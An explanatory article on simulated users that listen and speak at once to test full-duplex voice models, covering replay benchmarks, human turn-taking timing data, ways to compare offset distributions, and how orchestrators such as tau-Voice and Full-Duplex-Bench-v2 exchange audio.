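# Simulated users that listen and speak at the same time when testing full-duplex speech models

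## What a reactive duplex user simulator is

A reactive duplex user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a spoken conversation, so developers can test a speech model without paying people to talk to it. "Duplex" means the program can speak while the model is speaking. "Reactive" means it decides when to speak based on what the model is doing at that moment.

One test in OpenAI's guide to evaluating GPT-Live, a voice model that listens while it talks, illustrates the simulator's job. A simulated caller asks a restaurant's voice agent for a table on the patio. The agent finds that the slot is taken and starts to explain, perhaps with "I'm sorry, the patio at seven is". The caller interrupts to ask about another date. The agent should then stop talking promptly, check the new date, remember the patio request and complete the booking.

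When the agent begins its explanation, it has the floor, which is the right to speak that one party holds at a given moment. The caller's question is an interruption, also called barge-in, which is speech that starts while the other party is talking and tries to take the floor. Overlap occurs while both are speaking. If the caller had only murmured "mm-hmm", that would also have been overlap, but a harmless kind called a backchannel, a short listener sound that shows attention and doesn't try to take the floor. The agent should keep talking through it. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, while a half-duplex system does one at a time.

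Murmurs are hard to tell from interruptions. Many voice systems rely on a voice activity detector, a program that marks which stretches of audio contain speech, and a plain detector marks both "mm-hmm" and "what about Friday?" as speech. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent therefore breaks off mid-clause whenever its listener makes an encouraging noise, and users complain about this failure more than any other. Researchers also don't quite agree on how to distinguish backchannels from interruptions. The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used set of tests, counts a sound as a backchannel if it lasts under a second and has fewer than two words, so a quick "yeah, sure" doesn't qualify. *TurnBench* (2026) complains that each benchmark makes up its own definitions of backchannels and interruptions, without much regard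 for linguistic research.

### What a recording can and cannot test

The simplest way to test a full-duplex model is replay, in which the tester plays it fixed audio regardless of what it does. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. Each test has one input file, one recording of the model's output on the same clock, and a transcript with a time for each word. Replay is enough to test some behaviours. In 353 of the files, a speaker pauses and then continues, and the test checks only whether the model stays quiet during the pause. In the 216 of these that come from real conversations, the pause lasts between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds. The correct behaviour is the same for every model because it depends only on the file.

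With interruptions, however, the same file can test different things depending on when a model starts answering and how long it talks. The benchmark has 200 interruptions, and in each file the interrupting speech comes about seven seconds after the user's previous utterance and is followed by fifteen seconds of silence. A model that starts answering after one second and talks for ten is interrupted six seconds into its answer, as intended. A model that also starts after one second but talks for only four has been silent for two seconds by then, so the interruption is simply the next question. A model that takes six and a half seconds to start is interrupted on its first words.

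A recorded interruption can fail because of its wording as well as its timing. The restaurant caller's "what about another date?" makes sense only once the agent has reached the bad news. If the agent asks for a name first, the caller has nothing to object to yet. Whoever makes the recording can't know what the model will be saying at second seven.

A few months later, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested overlap directly. Its tests stream recorded user audio into the conversation while the model is speaking, in four scenarios: the user interrupts (200 cases), the user backchannels (99), the user turns to talk to someone else (100), or a stranger talks in the background (100). They measure how long the model takes to fall silent after the user starts speaking, and how long it takes to speak again after the user stops. The strength of replay is that every model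 gets exactly the same audio. The background voice, for example, is always 15 decibels quieter than normal and muffled above 3 kHz, with an echo at 100 milliseconds. But as Lu and colleagues point out about both versions, the tester logs the model's response, and that response doesn't change what comes next.

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide a speech model's behaviour into eight actions, testing four with replay and four with a live simulator. They use replay for waiting through a user's pause, ignoring irrelevant speech, taking the turn and backchannelling, because the input audio determines what the model should do. They use the simulator for stopping when the user cuts in, continuing to speak when the user murmurs, recovering after an interruption and interrupting the user, because they argue that the user's timing in these cases "cannot be predetermined by a fixed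 input timeline". The division in OpenAI's guide is similar, since its two replay modes cannot establish whether an agent yields, copes with backchannels or recovers.

Replay is still used, though, partly because it is easier to run. *An LLM Is All You Need* (November 2026) scores its model on both Full-Duplex-Bench versions and on InteractionBench, which plays the same recorded audio to every system. Dong and colleagues could run all 14 of their models on the replayed actions but only ten on the live ones, because the other four could not hold a live two-way conversation with the time-aligned transcripts that the simulator needs. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects to live automated examiners on principle, arguing that they make results less reproducible and make the test depend on the examiner's own abilities.

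That objection seems right. A simulated user that reacts to the model will behave differently with different models, and often differently from one run to the next with the same model. But replay still doesn't work for the cases above, where playing the same audio doesn't reproduce the same test.

### A partner that waits, and one that doesn't

A turn-by-turn simulated user waits for the model's reply to end, works out what to say, says it, and waits again. Because it hears each reply before responding, it can answer a clarifying question or change the date of a booking. This lets it test memory and task completion over a long conversation. But it never deliberately starts speaking over the model, so even many such conversations could fail to show that the model can't stop when a caller interrupts.

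It can also interrupt by accident. Most such partners use a silence threshold, the length of silence after which they treat the other party's turn as finished. Voice agents have long done the same, especially cascaded pipelines, which run speech recognition, a text language model (or, earlier, a hand-built dialogue manager) and speech synthesis in sequence. Lu and colleagues mention a threshold of about 300 milliseconds for cascaded pipelines that predate large language models, and about 500 as an example of a fixed setting. In the sample call that OpenAI publishes with its guide, the agent says it will check, pauses for 800 milliseconds, and then asks for the time and party size. Later it says "Checking that now" and pauses for 2.7 seconds before confirming the table. A partner with either threshold would have started talking during both pauses.

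A reactive duplex user simulator listens to the model's reply while the model is speaking. At any moment it can stay silent, murmur a backchannel such as "mm-hm", or interrupt, and it keeps listening throughout. The examiner in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) has a slow setting, in which it speaks only when the model has finished or has paused too long, and a fast setting, in which it may interrupt or backchannel.

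"Reactive" here describes when the simulated user speaks, which people often confuse with what it says. The simulator in *DuplexAct* chooses only when to play a prerecorded cue, which keeps the content the same across models. The slow examiner in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* rephrases its requests to suit the reply but waits its turn to speak. Lu and colleagues object that this benchmark's examiner follows a scripted family of tasks and is not a truly adaptive opponent. Their criticism is about the examiner's words and goals, so one could accept it and still find the examiner's timing useful.

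### The loop

Reactive simulators have very different components, but nearly all of them run the same loop. The loop is easiest to follow in the restaurant caller example.

1. *Hear.* The agent's audio arrives in small pieces while the agent is still talking. The simulator in *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) gets nothing but this sound, over a telephone connection. Others take a shortcut and read the agent's own transcript, as *τ-Voice* (2026) does in order to keep transcription errors out of the results.

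2. *Track the state of the conversation.* The simulator needs to know who is speaking, what the agent has said so far ("the patio at seven is") and what the caller still wants. For the first of these, Lu and colleagues offer a handy list of five states: nobody speaks, only the other party speaks, only oneself speaks, one has paused and is watching before going on, or both speak. They drew it up for the models under test, but it fits a simulated user just as well.

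3. *Decide whether to speak.* Each moment at which the caller could interrupt or backchannel is an opportunity, and most opportunities should pass unused. Some simulators decide by a fixed rule, for instance whenever the agent pauses for 200 milliseconds in mid-speech, and some put the question to a language model every so often.

4. *Choose the words.* "What about Friday?"

5. *Turn the words into speech*, unless the audio exists already.

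6. *Send the speech while still listening.* The agent may stop, or it may plough on, and the caller has to notice which.

The loop then starts again, now with both parties possibly talking. The steps don't have to happen in this order. OpenAI's simulated caller, for example, is itself a GPT-Live model, which jointly determines when to speak and what to say.

The main practical difficulty is that the agent keeps talking the whole time. If steps 3 to 5 take a second, the caller's question comes a second after the moment that prompted it, and by then the agent may have moved on to offering another evening. *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Model* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the delays. In its tests, a voice agent built as a cascaded pipeline took an average of 2.28 seconds to produce its first output after the user stopped speaking. The average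 fell to 0.68 seconds with parts that pass on partial results and a language model trained to judge when to speak. Part of the longer delay was spent making sure that the user had finished, which an interrupting caller can skip. A simulated user made from the same parts would still have the rest of the delay. Dong and colleagues use prerecorded cues partly for this reason, since they need no synthesis.

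### From text to live speech

Simulated users are much older than speech models that can be interrupted. In the late 1990s researchers began to test dialogue systems against statistical users that worked with intentions rather than sound. In the simplest version, the user's next act depends only on the system's last one, with a probability *P*(*a*<sub>u</sub> | *a*<sub>s</sub>). If the system asks for a date, the user usually gives one but occasionally says something else. Developers later used such simulators to train the part of a dialogue system that picks its next move, which takes far more conversations than anyone could hold with real people. These models represent the order of acts but not their timing, so neither party can respond early or late, or talk over the other.

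By 2009, researchers were planning simulators with a real speech interface, and a few wanted to simulate timing as well. Selfridge and Heeman (2012), in *A Temporal Simulator for Developing Turn-Taking Methods for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, judged existing simulation techniques inadequate for work on turn-taking and real users too expensive, so they built a simulator for the timing of turns. Wider demand for such simulators came later. Several companies were running full-duplex telephone agents by 2022, according to Lu and colleagues, but OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024 made customers expect a voice they could interrupt, and more than a dozen systems followed within two years.

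The simulator of Wang and colleagues, from that same year, is a halfway case. Two parties could now talk over each other in a simulation, but only the one under test chose when to. A program called U plays the user, and a program called M plays the machine being tested. M receives U's last turn piece by piece and may interrupt at any point during it. U's lines and interruptions come from a prepared set of dialogues, with 180 interruptions for each of four types (noise, denial, affirmation and a change of topic).

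The two replayed Full-Duplex-Bench versions followed in March and July 2025, and their successor with the live spoken examiner came out in October. *τ-Voice* followed in March 2026 with a simulated caller for customer-service tasks. In November, *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) listed several live simulators, including EchoChain, which combines an adaptive user with control over when the interruption comes. *Joi-Bench-Task* extends the *τ-Voice* caller and times the caller's interventions by how much of the agent's audio has played and what the agent's tools are doing, so the caller can, for example, change the date while a booking is still going through.

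## How people time their turns in conversation

A simulated caller that decides when to speak needs a standard for its timing, and human timing is the obvious choice. Researchers usually measure this with the floor-transfer offset, which is the start time of the new speaker's turn minus the end time of the previous speaker's turn. A positive offset is a gap and a negative one is an overlap.

Suppose the restaurant call opens with these four turn changes:

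| What is ending | Ends at | What is starting | Starts at | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's greeting | 2.0 s | The caller's request for a table on Friday, "please" | 2.2 s | +200 ms |
| The caller's "please" | 4.8 s | The agent's question about the time | 4.7 s | −100 ms |
| The agent's question | 5.4 s | The caller's "seven, on the patio, if you can" | 5.9 s | +500 ms |
| The caller's "if you can" | 8.0 s | The agent's bad news about the patio | 7.7 s | −300 ms |

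The average offset is 75 ms, although none of the four changes was close to that. The two gaps average 350 ms and the two overlaps average −200 ms. A figure for the typical gap is therefore unclear unless it comes with a statement of whether the average includes overlaps.

### Gaps and overlaps in recorded conversation

Modern research on turn-taking starts with *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), in which Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson studied tape recordings of natural conversations. They observed that one person talks at a time for the great majority of a conversation, that overlaps are common but brief, and that most turn changes have little or no gap or overlap. They explained this with a short set of rules. A speaker builds a turn from units such as a word, a clause or a sentence, and listeners can tell roughly where each unit will end.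 At the end of a unit, if the speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by asking them a question, that person must speak. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue. Because the first to start gets the turn, people have a reason to start early, which produces some overlap even when everyone follows the rules.

Sacks and colleagues gave examples but no distribution of timings. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) measured the offset between the end of a yes-or-no question and the start of its answer in video recordings of ten languages, from Danish and Japanese to languages of small indigenous communities. The average offset was 208 ms, according to the overview *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were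 fastest, at 7 ms, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469 ms, with English speakers at 236 ms. The same factors sped up answers in every language. For example, people confirmed faster than they denied, and they answered faster when the questioner was looking at them.

The results from the ten languages may not hold for all languages. *Expanded transition spaces* describes longer silences between turns in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, but the review *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages that found an average of only 59 ms between turns.

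Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, looked at every change of speaker, whether or not it followed a question. They used Dutch telephone and face-to-face conversations and two sets of "map tasks", in which one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. Software marked when people were speaking in the map tasks, and the Dutch timings came from word boundaries that people had checked.

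| | Dutch conversations | Scottish English map tasks | Swedish map tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn changes | 43,374 | 15,487 | 2,060 |
| Share overlapped | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Mean offset | 8 ms | 223 ms | 295 ms |
| Median offset | 111 ms | 110 ms | 130 ms |
| Standard deviation | 661 ms | 985 ms | 1,182 ms |
| Median of the gaps alone | 318 ms | 470 ms | 520 ms |

In all three datasets, the most common offset was a gap of about 200 ms. The spread of offsets within each dataset is much larger than the differences between the medians. The Dutch data leave out every offset beyond two seconds, so their full spread is even larger than reported.

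The medians of 110 to 130 ms cover gaps and overlaps together. When people in these recordings did leave a gap, its median length was three to four times as long. *Prompts versus Rules* misreads the combined medians as the time within which people answer each other and as the length of the gap between turns. A simulated user that always replied after 120 ms would match the combined median but would not reproduce the mix of overlaps and longer gaps in the data.

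*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) analysed 348 conversations, about 38 hours, from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls. About 30% of turn changes overlapped, with a median overlap of 205 ms. Both people spoke at once for only 3.8% of the total time. In the same collection, Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* (2013) found a median offset of 130 ms when both speakers were men and 30 ms when both were women.

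The share of overlaps is a poor target for a simulator unless the counting method is specified. Levinson and Torreira report a Dutch study in which telephone conversations had 52% overlaps by one count and 27% when only transitions from one speaker to the other were counted. *Turn-timing in signed conversations* gives figures for the ten languages studied by Stivers and colleagues, excluding overlaps shorter than 120 ms because listeners don't notice them. The shares range from 13.5% in Lao to 40% in Japanese.

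### Why listeners plan before the turn ends

A gap of 200 ms is too short for planning a reply. In the laboratory studies that Levinson and Torreira review, people take about 600 ms from seeing a picture to starting to name it: 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to divide them into syllables and 145 to prepare the movements. Describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball, takes about 1,500 ms.

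A person who gives a one-word answer after a 200 ms gap must have begun planning it at least 400 ms before the question ended. For a short sentence, they would have to begin about 1,300 ms before the end. The average unbroken stretch of speech in Switchboard lasts 1,680 ms, so the listener would have to start planning less than half a second into it. They can only do that by predicting what the speaker will say.

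Levinson and Torreira also describe a more direct test, in which people answered quiz questions while researchers recorded their brain activity. People could work out the answer early in some questions ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and only at the end of others. Activity associated with producing speech appeared within 500 ms of that point, even when much of the question was still to come.

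Heldner and Edlund are less convinced that people predict when a turn will end. People need at least about 200 ms to respond to a sound with their voice, and 41 to 45% of the turn changes in their data had longer gaps than that. In those cases the next speaker could have reacted to the end of the speech. Levinson and Torreira think 200 ms is far too low a threshold. A listener needs about 200 ms just to recognise a silence, because consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences nearly that long. Choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350 ms. A listener would therefore need about 550 ms to react, and 70 to 82% of the turn changes came in less than 500 ms.

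The two sides partly agree. Heldner and Edlund accept that people predict content and prepare replies early, and doubt only that they can predict when a turn will end to within a fraction of a second. In Levinson and Torreira's model, the listener also prepares early, but holds the reply until cues such as intonation signal that the turn is finishing. Levinson and Torreira describe an experiment in which people pressed a button when they thought a question was ending. They pressed about 100 ms after the end when the question had its normal final intonation. When the recording stopped at a grammatically complete point without that intonation, they took about 400 ms, apparently because they were waiting for silence.

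The average gap between turns is weaker evidence for early planning than it looks. *Overrated gaps* (2022) found that many stretches of speech in three collections were only one or two words long, too short for the other person to plan a full response. Often the next speaker was continuing something of their own rather than responding. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* adds that many turn changes lead into a backchannel or a filler such as "um", which presumably needs little planning. These objections make it hard to work out from gap lengths how early people start planning. They don't affect the quiz result, and I don't expect a better count of gaps to remove the need for early planning.

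### A simulator that waits for silence

When a simulated caller waits for silence before preparing a reply, the gap before it speaks is the silence threshold plus the preparation time. The simulator in *Prompts versus Rules* needs at least 500 ms plus the delay of its models. If the models took 700 ms, every ordinary reply would come at least 1,200 ms after the agent finished. Heldner and Edlund found that 82 to 95% of human turn changes take less than 1,000 ms, so these replies would all be as slow as the slowest 5 to 18% of human turn changes.

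A long delay before a reply can change what the reply means. Levinson and Torreira note that gaps of 700 ms or more are associated with refusals and other unwelcome answers. They quote a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers "Probably not" himself. If a simulated caller is slow to say yes, a voice agent that has learned from human recordings to treat silence this way might start offering alternatives.

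With a shorter silence threshold, the caller responds faster but is more likely to interrupt during a pause. Silence alone is a poor sign that a turn has ended because pauses within one person's speech tend to be longer than gaps between speakers. In Heldner and Edlund's map tasks, the median pause was 580 ms in Scottish English and 640 ms in Swedish, while the median gap was 470 ms and 520 ms, respectively. A 500 ms threshold would detect about half of the gaps but also 56 to 60% of the pauses.

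A better remedy is to prepare the reply while the agent is still talking. This can reduce the offset to the threshold if the reply is ready in time and the agent doesn't end somewhere unexpected. To go below the threshold, the simulator must anticipate the end of the turn, whether from the agent's words, its intonation or a model trained to predict turn ends.

### Backchannels

Backchannels account for much of the overlap in ordinary conversation. Levinson and Torreira listened to 200 randomly chosen overlaps from Switchboard and found a backchannel or a brief agreement such as "yeah" or "right" in 73% of them. If the sample is representative, the 38 hours of Switchboard recordings contain about 7,200 such overlaps, or roughly three a minute between the two speakers. The true rate of backchannels must be higher, since many occur while the other person is silent.

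In half of the sampled overlaps at turn changes, the main speaker caused the overlap by starting to talk while the listener was already murmuring. A simulated user that says "mm-hmm" at a suitable point in a pause can therefore still overlap with the agent if the agent resumes at that moment.

Levinson and Torreira found that overlapping backchannels often came after a point where the turn could have ended, or after a short silence. Others followed a hesitation, and overlapped because the speaker had already resumed by the time the listener murmured encouragement. Rising intonation may also invite a backchannel. In one of their transcripts, a woman telling a story says that Vera was on the phone "to her mom?", and her listener answers "mm hm" and lets her go on. Both know that she has more of the story to tell, although her sentence is complete.

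People also seem to anticipate these moments. Heldner and Edlund describe an experiment in which people listened to a recorded conversation and said "ah" as often as they could, as if they were taking part. On average, the "ah" came 102 ms after the end of an utterance, with a standard deviation of 454 ms. The experimenters estimated that even this minimal response takes about 400 ms to produce, so on average people must have started producing it about 300 ms before the utterance ended.

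Whether backchannels count as turns affects the other statistics. CANDOR contains 1,656 video chats between people who were told to talk as if they had just met. According to *The Relationship Between Surprisal and Prosodic Prominence in Conversation Reflects Intelligibility‐Oriented Pressures*, one version of its transcripts puts "yeah" and "mhm" in a separate column so that they don't break up the other person's turn. Heldner and Edlund's method counts them like any other speech. In *Very short utterances and timing in turn-taking* (Heldner, Edlund and colleagues, 2011), leaving out the intervals next to very short utterances moved the average offset closer to zero and widened the spread. A comparison between a simulator and human recordings therefore has to treat backchannels the same way in both.

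### Overlaps that compete for the floor

A negative offset can come from a helpful answer as easily as from an interruption. In one of Sacks and colleagues' transcripts, someone asks "What's yer name again please sir", and the other person starts giving the name just before the question ends. The question was already complete at "again", and "please sir" only made it more polite. The early answer doesn't take the turn away from the first speaker, who was already giving it up.

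The restaurant caller's "what about Friday?", by contrast, is an attempt to take the turn. When two people compete for a turn, they tend to get louder, slow down and repeat syllables or words until one gives up. These signs are fairly rare. Levinson and Torreira found repeated syllables or words in 8% of their sampled overlaps, and an abandoned turn in about 20%. Some of the abandoned turns weren't competitive, because when two people happen to start together, one of them usually just stops.

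The offset has a further drawback for testing speech models, because the offset of an interruption depends on when the interrupted person stops talking. If the caller breaks in and the agent stops 400 ms later, the offset is −400 ms. If the agent talks for two more seconds before stopping, the same interruption has an offset of −2,000 ms. If the caller gives up first, the agent keeps the turn and there is no offset to record. So a simulator can look too aggressive because the model under test was slow to yield. *Measuring Turn-Taking Offsets in Human-Human Dialogues* (Lunsford, Heeman and Rennie, 2016) recommends handling interruptions, simultaneous starts and late backchannels separately, since mixing them in makes turn-taking appear more disorderly than it is. That separation seems essential when the users are simulated.

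### Comparing two sets of offsets

To find out whether a simulator's timing resembles human timing, one has to compare two distributions. The mean and the standard deviation are the natural place to start, but two quite different distributions can share a mean. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole shape. It requires sorting the offsets into bins, such as 100 ms each, and finding the share of offsets in each bin. Call the human share in bin *i* *p*<sub>i</sub>, the simulator's share *q*<sub>i</sub>, and the average of the two *m*<sub>i</sub>. Then

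JSD = ½ Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub> / *m*<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub> / *m*<sub>i</sub>)

where an empty bin adds nothing to its own sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no bin in common.

Suppose that people overlap by 200 ms a quarter of the time, leave a 200 ms gap half the time, and leave a 600 ms gap the remaining quarter. A simulator leaves a 200 ms gap every time. Both means are 200 ms. The standard deviations are 283 ms and zero. In the three bins, the human shares are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the simulator's are 0, 1 and 0, and the averages are 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The human half of the formula comes to ½ × 0.21 and the simulator's half to ½ × 0.42, so the divergence is about 0.31. (Some software reports the square root, here 0.56.)

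A simulator could also match the standard deviation and still time its turns differently from people. A second simulator that overlaps by 83 ms half the time and leaves a 483 ms gap the other half has the same mean and standard deviation as the people, but none of its timings fall in the same bins as theirs, so its divergence is 1.

The divergence ignores distance. A simulator that always misses the human bins by 100 ms gets the same score of 1 as one that always misses by five seconds, so the mean and the spread should be reported with it. None of the three measures shows whether the offsets came in the right places. A simulator could draw its offsets at random from human recordings and match the distribution almost perfectly, yet hesitate for a second over "hello" and answer a difficult question too soon. Heldner and Edlund remark that a delay that suits one situation can be awkward in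 another. Meyer, Alday and colleagues (2018), in *Working Together*, found that people answer faster when the answer is easy to plan, a pattern that random draws would not reproduce.

### Service calls and conversations with machines

Most of these numbers come from people chatting or solving puzzles together. A customer calling a company is in a different situation, and none of the four main studies measured such calls separately. Some of Sacks and colleagues' transcripts show someone at a desk taking a caller's name, but only as examples, without timing statistics. The closest measured case is Verbmobil, a collection of conversations in which people arranged travel. Excluding overlaps, the average gap was 380 ms in English, 363 ms in German and 389 ms in Japanese. These are geometric means, which give long gaps less weight. Levinson and Torreira describe the conversations as telephone calls,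 but Heldner and Edlund list the speakers as having had eye contact, so the figures may not represent phone calls well.

Turn timing in service calls probably differs from the average. In the studies that Heldner and Edlund review, gaps were shorter in arguments than in friendly chats, and longer when tasks were harder or took more mental effort. An angry customer would then leave shorter gaps than average, and one looking for an order number would leave longer ones.

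There is even less evidence on how people time their turns with machines, because all of these recordings are of people talking to people. Levinson and Torreira report that people adjust their gaps to match their partner's, and change them again when they change partners. A caller might therefore slow down with a voice agent that takes two seconds to reply, in which case a simulator that exactly matched the timing in Switchboard would be too quick. Heldner and Edlund mention informal tests in their laboratory in which very short gaps before a machine's reply could be highly disturbing, but those tests don't show how quickly people answer machines, which is what a simulated user has to reproduce.

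## Exchanging audio in both directions at once

A simulated caller can't reproduce a 200 ms gap, or any other human timing, unless its audio and the agent's audio stay synchronized. Keeping them synchronized is difficult because the agent keeps talking while the caller computes.

Some developers put the simulated user and the speech model on a shared simulated clock, which they stop whenever the user needs to compute. Others let both stream audio in real time, as in a phone call, and accept the delay that the user's computation causes.

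### A clock that can stop

*τ-Voice* uses a simulated clock that advances in ticks, which are fixed time steps of 200 ms by default. In each tick, the orchestrator, the program that passes audio between the two parties, gives the agent exactly 200 ms of the caller's audio and gives the caller the same amount of the agent's. Either slice can contain speech or silence, so both parties can talk at once. The orchestrator can wait as long as necessary between ticks. If the caller takes 1.5 seconds to decide something, the agent gets its next slice 1.5 seconds late in real time, but the audio has no gap.

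This works because the voice services under test don't need a simulated call to run in real time, according to Sierra, the company that developed *τ-Voice*. OpenAI's Realtime, Google's Gemini Live and xAI's Grok timestamp events by the amount of audio they have received. After ten seconds of audio, the service treats the call as ten seconds long, even if the tester took a minute to send it. Sierra could therefore choose the text model that played the caller best, regardless of speed, and chose GPT-4.1.

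The agent's service doesn't deliver its speech in neat slices of 200 ms. It may send several seconds of speech almost at once, so the orchestrator keeps the surplus in a buffer. Two equations describe what happens in tick *t*:

*a*<sub>t</sub> = (*B*<sub>t−1</sub> ⊕ *ã*<sub>t</sub>)[0 : τ]

*B*<sub>t</sub> = ∅ after an interruption, and otherwise (*B*<sub>t−1</sub> ⊕ *ã*<sub>t</sub>)[τ : ]

Here *B*<sub>t−1</sub> is the audio left over from the previous tick, *ã*<sub>t</sub> is the new audio from the service, ⊕ joins the two end to end, and τ is 200 ms. In the first equation, the orchestrator plays the first 200 ms of the joined audio to the caller. In the second, it keeps the rest for later, or discards it if there has been an interruption.

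The agent's transcript, which the caller reads instead of listening, often arrives before the matching audio. A caller who could read ahead might object to bad news that the agent hadn't spoken yet. The orchestrator therefore releases the text in proportion to the audio played:

*T*<sub>t</sub> = *T*[0 : (*A*<sub>played</sub> / *A*<sub>total</sub>) · |*T*|]

If the agent has played a quarter of the audio for an utterance, the caller can read the first quarter of its characters.

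### One interruption, tick by tick

Suppose the restaurant's agent says, "I'm sorry, the patio at seven is booked. We do have a table inside at that time." The reply has 80 characters and takes four seconds to say, so the orchestrator releases four characters per tick. Suppose also that the service has delivered all the audio by the end of tick 8. By the end of tick 9, the agent has played 1,800 ms and the buffer holds the remaining 2,200 ms.

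| Tick | Simulated time | Agent's audio | Text released | Left in buffer | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8–2.0 s | 200 ms of speech | "ked." | 2,000 ms | Silent |
| 11 | 2.0–2.2 s | 200 ms of speech | " We " | 1,800 ms | Starts "What about Friday?" |
| 12 | 2.2–2.4 s | 200 ms of speech | "do h" | 0 ms (1,600 discarded) | Still speaking |
| 13 | 2.4–2.6 s | Silence | None | 0 ms | Still speaking |

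The clock stops after tick 10 while the caller's language model reads that the patio is full and decides to interrupt, and a synthesizer produces the audio for the question. Even if this takes 1.5 seconds, the caller starts speaking at 2.0 seconds of simulated time. In a real-time call, the caller would have started at 3.5 seconds, when the agent had already reached "a table inside at".

In this example, the agent's service detects the caller during tick 12 and the orchestrator empties the buffer, so the agent and caller overlap for 400 ms. The agent doesn't always stop when the caller speaks. In a call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, which *τ-Voice* publishes in full, the caller says "Yeah, that's it" over the agent, and the agent continues its explanation.

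Clearing the buffer can leave the agent with an inaccurate record of what the caller heard. The agent's service generated the offer of an indoor table, but the caller never heard it. *Joi-Bench-Task* warns that an agent may skip information after an interruption if it counts all transmitted audio as heard. The agent therefore needs a record of both how much audio it sent and how much of that audio the orchestrator played.

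The text release also has a weakness in assuming the agent speaks at a constant speed. If the same four seconds included a one-second pause after "booked.", the text would be 10 characters behind the speech when the pause began and 10 ahead when it ended. By then the caller could read "We do hav" before hearing any of it. Another weakness is that the formula compares the audio played with the audio received so far. If the whole transcript arrived with only half of the audio, the formula taken literally would release the words twice as fast as the agent spoke them.

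In the jigsaw call, the caller does seem to have read ahead. It murmurs "mm-hmm" as the agent begins to ask, "Would you like to exchange it for one of those?" The prompt that produced the murmur already contains the question as far as "one of tho", which the agent reaches about two seconds later, if the tick-by-tick record is accurate.

### Putting overlapping speech in order

A text model reads one line after another, so the orchestrator also has to turn overlapping speech into a script. *τ-Voice* calls this linearization. Stretches of speech that don't overlap go in chronological order. When two partly overlap, the one that started first goes first. When one party speaks entirely within the other's turn, the orchestrator splits the longer turn at the moment the shorter one ended and inserts the shorter one there.

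In the example above, the agent stops at 2.4 seconds while the caller is still asking about Friday. The two stretches partly overlap, so the script has the agent's words up to "We do h", followed by the whole of "What about Friday?" If the caller had instead murmured "mm-hmm" from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds, the script would have the agent's words up to "the patio at seve", then "mm-hmm", then the rest of the agent's words, starting with "n is booked".

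The script preserves the words but loses most of the timing. It puts "We do h" before the caller's question, although the agent said it during the question. The two prompts that *τ-Voice* publishes for the caller's decisions to interrupt and to backchannel contain no times, so the language model can't tell from them whether an overlap lasted 200 ms or two seconds. The orchestrator has this timing and uses separate numerical thresholds for things such as the length of a silence.

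### What the stopped clock changes

An agent might behave differently when audio arrives late, even if the service timestamps events by how much audio it has received. *τ-Voice* tested this by adding five-second delays to the simulated caller's responses and found no adverse effects on the agents. The caller's processing takes about 1.5 seconds or less in 95% of cases, so the test was harsher than normal use. The result makes an obvious breakdown unlikely, but a small effect is still possible because the paper reports the test in a single sentence, without the number of calls or any scores.

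The agent's service keeps running while the simulated clock is stopped, so an agent still working on a reply could finish it without any simulated time passing. It would then look faster than it would with a live caller. This probably doesn't happen often, because the simulated caller mostly computes while the agent is talking or after it has finished.

The ticks also limit the caller's timing to steps of 200 ms, which is as long as the most common gap in human conversation. The caller receives a slice of the agent's speech only when the tick is over, and its own words start in a later tick. Shorter ticks would allow finer timing but require more exchanges.

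In return, the tester gets timing that is easy to set and repeat. One second of silence is always five ticks, however busy the computer or network is. With a fixed random seed, background noises and lost packets also occur at the same simulated times in each run. The words still vary between runs because language models produce them. OpenAI's model completed 71% of the retail tasks with clean audio in the main results but 67.5% across two runs, which implies about 64% in the other run.

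### Streaming in real time

Lin and colleagues stream audio in real time in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*. Their orchestrator keeps two connections open for the whole conversation, one to the simulated user and one to the model under test. Both use WebRTC, the technology behind live calls in web browsers. Audio passes in both directions in 10 ms frames, at 48,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, so each frame has 480 samples, or 960 bytes. The orchestrator sends 100 frames per second to each party.

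Few models produce audio in exactly this form, so each has an adapter that converts its audio and cuts it into frames. To test a new model, a developer only has to write a new adapter. Lin and colleagues used the same orchestrator for OpenAI's commercial GPT-Realtime and for Moshi and Freeze-Omni, which they ran on the models' official servers. The models don't need to support a clock that can stop.

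When a model doesn't supply audio in time, its adapter fills the missing frames with silence. If the model falls 50 ms behind, its partner hears five silent frames, possibly in the middle of a word. A longer delay could exceed the partner's silence threshold and look like the end of a turn. The partner might then start talking, and the recording would show an interruption caused by a slow server.

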